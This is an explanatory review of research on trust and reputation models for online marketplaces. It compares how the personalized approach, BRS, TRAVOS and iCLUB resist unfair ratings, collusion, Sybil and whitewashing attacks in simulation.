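Honest sellers' advantage depended on how many sellers could bid. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 90 sellers, 30 at each of three rates of cheating. When each buyer admitted 30 bidders, honest sellers made more sales, but the sellers who cheated most earned the most. Honest sellers earned the most when each buyer admitted only six bidders.

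The pricing formula helps explain the reversal. If a product costs 8 and has a surplus of 2, an honest seller competing among 30 bidders earns 2/30, or about 0.07, ignoring rewards. A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing keeps 8.07, as much as 121 honest sales would bring. With six bidders, honest profit rises to 0.33 and cheating is worth only 25 honest sales. Fewer bidders also mean larger rewards for honest buyers, because E shrinks with the square of m. The drawback for buyers is weaker competition, since each seller keeps a sixth of the surplus instead of a thirtieth. The fourth proposition sets no maximum number of bidders, so a buyer can't use it to work out how many bidders would make honesty less profitable than cheating.

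### Side payments and collusion

Other researchers had proposed paying buyers directly for honest ratings, in schemes known as side payments. In Jurca and Faltings's 2003 scheme, broker agents buy and sell ratings, and they pay a buyer only if its rating of a seller matches the next buyer's. In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's 2005 scheme, other buyers make the payments instead of brokers, and the payments are based on a scoring rule. In both schemes, honest rating is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no buyer gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

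Zhang and colleagues objected that these schemes can have dishonest equilibria too. If buyers agree to praise a bad seller, their ratings match and they all collect payments, while an honest buyer who disagrees gets nothing. Jurca and Faltings addressed this in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007) by designing payments that make colluding liars lose money. According to Zhang and colleagues, these payments work when all buyers may collude but don't share their earnings, if the scheme has some honest ratings for comparison. If colluders share their earnings, the payments work only against small groups. Zhang and colleagues added that this work didn't cover sellers who collude with buyers.

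Zhang and Cohen argue for their own mechanism with a worked example. Four buyers collude with a dishonest seller and rate it 1, while two honest buyers rate it 0. Another buyer uses the personalized approach, recognizes the four as untrustworthy and leaves them off its neighbor list. If other buyers do the same, the colluders' standing stays low and they earn little reward. But this assumes the buyer already has enough experience to recognize the liars. To a new buyer, the colluders would appear honest, because they gave four of the six ratings.

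Colluders can also raise one another's standing. If they always give the same ratings, the trust model can place them on one another's lists, and the recursive formula then passes standing among them. In the six-buyer example, B3 to B6 list only one another and, by the formula as printed, end up with all the standing. The formula would give the same result if those four were colluding.

Zhang and Cohen listed a collusion experiment as future work in 2007, and again with Larson in 2012. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran one in *A simulation framework for measuring robustness of incentive mechanisms* (2015). They began with rational buyers who rated honestly, added a growing number of attackers, and let the rational buyers switch to whichever strategy earned more. They measured a mechanism's robustness as the largest share of attackers at which the rational buyers stayed honest. They compared Zhang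 and Cohen's mechanism with two versions of side payments and with a credibility mechanism, which makes the buyer and seller both report on a sale and suspends both if their reports disagree.

Zhang and Cohen's mechanism was the most robust of the four against attackers who always reported the opposite of the truth, but the least robust against colluders who bought from trustworthy sellers and rated them badly. The credibility mechanism did best against those colluders. Liu and colleagues explained that the colluders joined one another's networks and became reputable, so they earned enough to make honest buyers switch. This contradicts, at least for this form of attack, the earlier claim that Zhang and Cohen's mechanism would handle collusion better than its rivals.

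### Markets with limited stock

The rewards also have to outweigh the disadvantage of helping competing buyers. When good sellers have little stock, as hotels do in peak season, a buyer who praises one may find it sold out next time. An honest complaint can also hurt the buyer, because it sends other buyers to the good sellers. Noorian, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Determining the optimal reporting strategy in competitive e-marketplaces*, studied what buyers should report in such markets.

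In 2012, Liu, Zhang and Li, in *An Incentive Mechanism to Promote Honesty in E-marketplaces with Limited Inventory*, redesigned the scheme for a market where each seller offers one product per period and there are more buyers than products. Sellers no longer choose the rewards. A central operator sets the prices and decides who gets to buy.

The operator first scores each buyer's honesty. If q is a seller's reputation and r is the buyer's average rating of that seller, both between 0 and 1, the buyer's score for that seller is

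q × G(r) + (1 − q) × G(1 − r)

where G is a proper scoring rule, a function chosen so that this expression is highest only when r equals q. The operator scales G so that the best possible score is 1 and the worst is 0, then averages the buyer's scores across sellers, giving more weight to sellers it has rated more often. With the common quadratic rule and a seller whose reputation is 0.9, a buyer whose ratings average 0.9 scores 1, one averaging 0.5 scores 0.80 and one averaging 0.1 scores 0.21.

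This score rewards agreement with the seller's reputation, which comes from all buyers' ratings, weighted by their honesty scores. If most buyers lie, the reputation may be wrong, and honest buyers will then score badly. Liu and colleagues assumed a reputation model that measures sellers' honesty correctly. Their redesign has no equivalent of private reputation to correct a misleading majority.

Prices rise with a seller's reputation. In the simulation, a full-quality product costs 1 to make, and the operator's formula sets the price at about 0.71q² + 0.58q for a seller with reputation q. A seller with a reputation of 1 receives 1.28 and earns 0.28 per sale. At 0.85 it earns 0.15, at 0.6 it breaks even, and below that it loses money and has reason to leave. Buyers gain more from reputable sellers despite the higher prices. If a full-quality product is worth 2 to a buyer and value falls in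 proportion to quality, the buyer gains 0.72 from a seller with a reputation of 1 and 0.60 from one at 0.6.

The operator then ranks sellers by reputation and buyers by honesty score, and matches them from the top down. Buyers with low scores may get nothing. To give newcomers a chance, the operator sets aside a share of the products (10% in the simulation) and assigns them at random to buyers who have not yet received one. An honest rating may still help a competitor, but it also raises the buyer's own rank.

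In a simulated market that grew to 600 buyers and 60 sellers, buyers who were more honest had higher scores and gained more in total, and sellers who were more honest earned more per product. Honest sellers who joined late did as well as those who joined at the start. But every simulated buyer and seller was honest at least half the time, so the experiment didn't test the scoring rule against a dishonest majority.

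## How well the method withstands lying and manipulation

The main test of the personalized approach against its rivals is a 2008 simulation in which Zhang and colleagues compared it with BRS, which discards ratings far from the pooled estimate, and TRAVOS, which discounts advisors whose past advice served the buyer badly. The simulated market had 90 buyers and 6 sellers and ran for 60 days. Two sellers never cheated, two cheated in 25% of their sales and two in 50%. Buyers made at most one purchase a day, and each day six left and six new ones joined. The researchers varied the share of dishonest buyers from 20% to 80%. Buyers judged sellers only by advisors' ratings, so that differences in the results would come from how each method handled advice.

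### Measuring who catches the liars

Each method had to sort advisors into honest and dishonest. Counting correct labels can be misleading here. If 30% of buyers lie, a method that calls everyone honest is right 70% of the time but catches nobody. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of liars caught, TN the honest buyers cleared, FP the honest buyers wrongly accused, and FN the liars missed. An MCC of 1 means every label is right, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every label is wrong. Suppose 27 of 90 buyers lie, and a method catches 18 of them but also accuses 9 honest buyers. It labels 80% of buyers correctly, but its MCC is only 0.52.

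The personalized approach had the highest MCC at every share of dishonest buyers, followed by TRAVOS and then BRS. The pattern was much the same for buyers' profits and for the share of purchases in which the seller delivered as promised.

For these results, Zhang and colleagues used the weight on private reputation that performed best. They chose the number of bins for TRAVOS the same way, but left BRS at the cut-offs its designers had recommended. A real buyer cannot tune the weight like this without knowing how many advisors lie.

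Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, repeated the comparison in the same market and defended the tuning as a fair way to compare each method at its best. But he acknowledged that buyers who are new to a market may not reach this level of performance. He suggested that buyers could learn ε and γ, the settings that determine the weight, from their own experience and their estimate of whether most advisors lie, but he left the method for doing so to future work. The comparison therefore shows only how well the approach can do with the right weight, not with one chosen in advance.

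### When half or more of the advisors lie

Simulated buyers using the personalized approach did worse when 40% of advisors lied, because they still gave weight to public reputation, which had become unreliable. Once more than 50% of advisors lied, the buyers relied on private reputation alone. The tuning probably helped most at this point, since the buyers stopped using the majority's opinion just as most advisors became dishonest.

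BRS did about as well as chance when half the buyers lied, and much worse when most did. In a 120-day run with half the buyers lying, it eventually labeled almost everyone dishonest. To see why, suppose half the advisors always give an honest seller a 1 and the other half always give it a 0, so the pooled estimate is 0.5. The filter rejects any advisor whose range excludes that estimate. After six ratings each, an honest advisor's range starts at 0.52 and a liar's ends at 0.48, so the filter rejects both. After only five each, both ranges would include 0.5 and the filter would keep both advisors, so more evidence makes the filter worse in this case.

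### Buyers with little experience

When 30% of buyers lied, BRS and the personalized approach both did much better in the first ten days than TRAVOS, which needs a record of each advisor's past advice. Zhang and colleagues also found that the personalized approach beat TRAVOS both for buyers who made many purchases and for those who made few. Its lead was larger for buyers who made few purchases, and it shrank as they gained experience.

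The 2011 study added a comparison between the full personalized approach and a version that used only private reputation. The full version missed fewer liars, especially when buyers had little experience. Zhang did not report how many honest advisors each version wrongly accused, so the comparison does not show whether the full version was also better at recognizing them.

Public reputation helped in these tests because 70% of buyers were honest. Neither study tested on its own the harder case, in which inexperienced buyers face a dishonest majority.

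### Sellers who change their behavior

If an advisor truthfully reports good service and the seller then starts cheating, TRAVOS counts the advice as inaccurate once the buyer has a bad experience. The personalized approach avoids this mistake by comparing only ratings from the same time window.

Zhang and colleagues tested the personalized approach and TRAVOS with sellers who cheated for a quarter or half of the 60 days. Some spread their cheating evenly, some started honest and turned dishonest, and others did the reverse. The personalized approach detected liars almost equally well with all three kinds of seller. TRAVOS became much less accurate after day 45. It did worst with sellers who switched once, from honest to dishonest, when its accuracy fell almost to chance. Sellers who began by cheating did less damage because buyers soon stopped dealing with them.

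The authors credited BRS's ability to handle changing sellers to its forgetting factor, but neither the 2008 nor the 2011 study ran BRS with such sellers. Like Gorner's thesis, the 2011 study tried pairing ratings from different windows. It multiplied a pair's weight by a forgetting factor for each window the two ratings were apart, so with a factor of 0.5, a pair two windows apart counts as a quarter of a pair. Higher factors made the results depend slightly more on how sellers behaved.

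In 2013, Zhang and Cohen tested whether changes in sellers' behavior would push honest buyers off other buyers' neighbor lists. The market had 90 buyers and 18 sellers. A third of the buyers never lied, a third lied in 20% of their ratings, and a third lied in 40%. They averaged the results over 500 runs for each of four kinds of seller, including sellers who switched from honest to dishonest or from dishonest to honest.

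| Day | Lists with an honest buyer | Lists with a buyer lying 20% of the time | Lists with a buyer lying 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.04 | 4.13 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 2.22 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 14.2 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Each buyer had five neighbors, so if every list held only honest buyers, each honest buyer would be on 15 lists. By day 60 they were on an average of 14.2, about 95% of the maximum. The standard deviation never exceeded 0.40, so the kind of seller made little difference. This is good evidence that the method can identify honest advisors when sellers change, but only about a fifth of the ratings in this market were unfair. The test also ranked advisors instead of measuring how useful they were. A buyer who lies 20% of the time still gives mostly accurate advice, but is dropped from the lists when more honest advisors are available.

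### Flooding

The evidence on flooding is the weakest of the four. The 2008 experiment tested only BRS, and used many honest ratings instead of a burst of false ones. With 20% of buyers lying, BRS began to reject honest buyers after 20 to 40 days, and rejected more of them when buyers gave more ratings.

The filter rejected some honest advisors because they had given too few ratings. A seller with 500 positive ratings and no negative ones has a pooled estimate of 0.998. For an advisor who has given that seller three positive ratings, the upper cut-off is 0.9975. The pooled estimate is above this cut-off, so the filter rejects the advisor as too negative, even though the advisor agrees with everyone else.

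The case for the personalized approach rests on its design, which pairs at most one of an advisor's ratings per seller and window and discounts advice in a way that limits how much one advisor can affect a seller's score. However many ratings an advisor with trust value T submits in a window, they count as fewer than 2T/(1 − T) ratings. This limit is 2 at a trust value of 0.5 but 18 at 0.9, so an advisor who has earned a buyer's trust can still do considerable damage. The limits apply to each account separately, which gives an attacker a reason to open more accounts.

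### Sellers who plan their cheating

In most of these tests, dishonest buyers and sellers followed fixed patterns and did not adapt to the trust model. A real cheat could study how the model works and exploit its weaknesses. Reid Kerr, also at Waterloo, and Cohen looked at what sellers could gain this way. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested several ways to cheat:

- Reputation lag: the seller cheats many buyers before the first of them discovers the fraud. In the simulation, buyers learned the outcome of a purchase after 14 days, so a seller making ten sales a day could cheat 140 buyers before the first complaint.
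- Value imbalance: the seller builds a reputation on cheap goods and then cheats on an expensive one. Under the beta formula, eight honest $5 sales are enough for a score of 0.9.
- Re-entry: the seller abandons an account with a bad reputation and opens a new one.
- Initial window: the seller cheats buyers who rely on their own experience and have not yet found trustworthy sellers.
- Exit: the seller cheats as much as possible just before leaving the market.

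They also discovered that a seller could win sales unfairly, and interfere with the trust system, by posting very large numbers of offers.

The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers, a third of whom used the cheating strategy being tested. Buyers always reported their experiences honestly, which is the best case for the trust models. The attacks still succeeded, and the cheats didn't need to know which model was in use. Combinations of attacks defeated every model tested.

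Kerr and Cohen tested BRS, TRAVOS, a model by Yu and Singh that gathers advice from a network of neighbors, and a model by Tran and Cohen in which buyers learn only from their own purchases. They also tested their own Basic Trunits, in which sellers must put up units of trust as security for each sale. They did not test the personalized approach, so their results don't show directly how it would perform. But it shares some of the weaknesses they exploited. It gives a $5 sale and a $500 sale the same weight, and it cannot warn buyers about fraud that nobody has discovered yet.

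The 2013 framework partly defends against cheats who return under new names. Buyers admit unknown sellers to an auction with a probability that starts at 1 and falls over time to a small fixed value. Once the probability has fallen, a returning cheat gets few chances to sell, but so does an honest newcomer.

### Advisors who plan their lying

In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings* (2012), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University compared a constant attack, in which advisors always lie, with three more elaborate strategies. In a camouflage attack, advisors rate honestly until they earn trust, then start lying. In a whitewashing attack, they abandon their accounts and return under new identities. In a Sybil attack, the attackers control many fake identities, which the researchers modeled as a market where dishonest accounts outnumber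 honest ones. They also combined Sybil attacks with camouflage and whitewashing.

The simulation ran for 100 days with 20 sellers and 20 buyers, each of whom made one purchase a day. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, competed for half of all purchases. Six of the buyers were attackers who tried to help the dishonest large seller, and the other 14 were honest. In the Sybil attacks, 14 buyers were attackers and 6 were honest.

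The researchers measured robustness as the honest large seller's sales minus the dishonest one's, divided by the number of purchases honest buyers were expected to make from the two. A score of 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest seller, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. In a Sybil attack, the six honest buyers made about 300 of these purchases, so a score of 0.67 means roughly 250 went to the honest seller and 50 to the dishonest one.

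The test included BRS, TRAVOS, the personalized approach and iCLUB, a 2011 model by Siyuan Liu, Jie Zhang and others that groups similar ratings into clusters. A buyer using iCLUB first compares its own ratings of a seller with advisors' ratings of that seller, and ignores any advisor outside its cluster. If the buyer has too little experience with the seller, it looks for advisors who have agreed with it about every other seller. If it finds none, it follows the majority. The first step is private and local, and Zhang and Cohen's 2008 classification contained no method with that combination.

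| Model | Constant | Camouflage | Whitewashing | Sybil | Sybil camouflage | Sybil whitewashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRS | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalized | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |

(Scores can slightly exceed 1 because the number of purchases from the two large sellers varied by chance.)

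The personalized approach withstood every attack by a minority. Against a plain Sybil attack, it made mistakes early, when buyers still relied on public reputation, and improved as they gained experience. Camouflage made the Sybil attack more effective because the attackers had good reputations when they started lying, and buyers needed time to lower their trust. Sybil whitewashing defeated the approach completely. Each attacker gave one false rating a day and then opened a new account, so buyers never had enough rating pairs with any account to judge it by private reputation. They had to rely on public reputation, which the attackers controlled.

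The beta formula shows how public reputation fails when the majority is dishonest. A new account's public reputation is 1/3 if its only rating disagrees with the majority and 2/3 if it agrees. A liar whose only rating agrees with a dishonest majority therefore appears more trustworthy than an unknown advisor, who scores 0.5.

iCLUB's results against Sybil attacks varied widely between runs. A buyer that happened to start with the honest large seller could judge it from experience and stay with it, but a buyer that started with the dishonest one could get stuck there in the same way.

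The market's small size favored methods that rely on personal experience. Each honest buyer made about 100 purchases from only 20 sellers, and about half of those purchases were from the two large sellers. In a larger market, buyers would take longer to build private reputations, so the personalized approach would probably recover more slowly from a Sybil attack.

### Combining models

TRAVOS and the personalized approach often gave attackers only slightly lower trust than honest advisors, which is not enough when most advisors are attackers. Lizi Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with 14 liars whose trust value is 0.4 and 6 honest advisors at 0.6. Each rates an honest seller once. If the buyer multiplies each rating by the advisor's trust value, the seller's score is (3.6 + 1) / (5.6 + 3.6 + 2), or 0.41. A dishonest seller would get 0.59. Zhang and Cohen's own discounting rule gives the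 honest seller a similar score, 0.43.

Removing every advisor with a trust value below 0.5 solves the problem in this example, because only the six honest advisors remain. The honest seller's score rises to 4.6/5.6, or 0.82. The researchers therefore tried removing distrusted advisors first and then applying BRS or iCLUB to the remaining ratings.

| Combination | Whitewashing | Sybil | Sybil camouflage | Sybil whitewashing |
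|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, then BRS | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Personalized, then iCLUB | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| TRAVOS, then BRS | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
| TRAVOS, then iCLUB | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BRS, then personalized | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.58 |

The order in which the methods are combined matters. When BRS ran first, it removed honest advisors, and the personalized approach could not restore them. TRAVOS followed by BRS failed against Sybil camouflage because TRAVOS scored most attackers just above the 0.5 cut-off.

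The personalized approach's success against Sybil whitewashing is harder to explain. The researchers say the approach gave the attackers trust values slightly below 0.5, so the cut-off removed them. But under the published formula, a new account that agrees with a dishonest majority has a public reputation of 2/3 and should pass the cut-off. The result may therefore depend on how the simulation calculated trust.

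In *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, a longer account of the same experiments, Lizi Zhang (2012) argues that under a Sybil whitewashing attack, a market using only BRS or only the personalized approach would fill with dishonest sellers until honest buyers left. The simulation did not test this because its buyers and sellers could not leave in response to losses.

### Later models

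Siwei Jiang, Jie Zhang and Yew-Soon Ong took a different approach in 2013 with MET, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose advisors. Each buyer keeps a network of advisors with a trust value for each. The buyer regularly collects its advisors' networks, then mixes and randomly alters them to produce a candidate network. It adopts the candidate only if that network predicts its own experience with sellers more accurately than its current one. In simulations, MET coped with four common attacks and with combinations of them. Since a buyer tests each network against its own purchases, it needs some experience before it can tell a good network from a bad one.

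Athirai Irissappane and Jie Zhang extended clustering to markets where buyers rate several criteria, such as quality and delivery time. Their method uses biclustering, which groups advisors and criteria at the same time. It can find advisors who agree with the buyer on delivery time even if they disagree on quality. The buyer can then use the reliable part of an advisor's ratings instead of accepting or rejecting all of them.

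Researchers tested all of these models against attacks they had thought of in advance, so a worse attack may exist. Jie Zhang's group later used information theory to look for the worst case directly. They measured how much information a rating gives a buyer about a seller, however the buyer interprets it.

Suppose a seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and 30% of advisors always report the opposite of the truth while the rest are honest. If the buyer knows this percentage but not which advisors lie, one rating provides about 0.12 of the 1 bit of information needed to know whether the seller is good. If 70% always lie, a rating is just as informative, because the buyer can assume the opposite of what it hears. Those attackers would do more harm by lying only about 71% of the time, because half of all ratings would then be false and a rating would give the buyer no information about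 the seller.

Constant lying is not always the most harmful strategy. The group also found that camouflage attacks are far from the worst, and that ratings can still be of some use under the most harmful attacks it identified.
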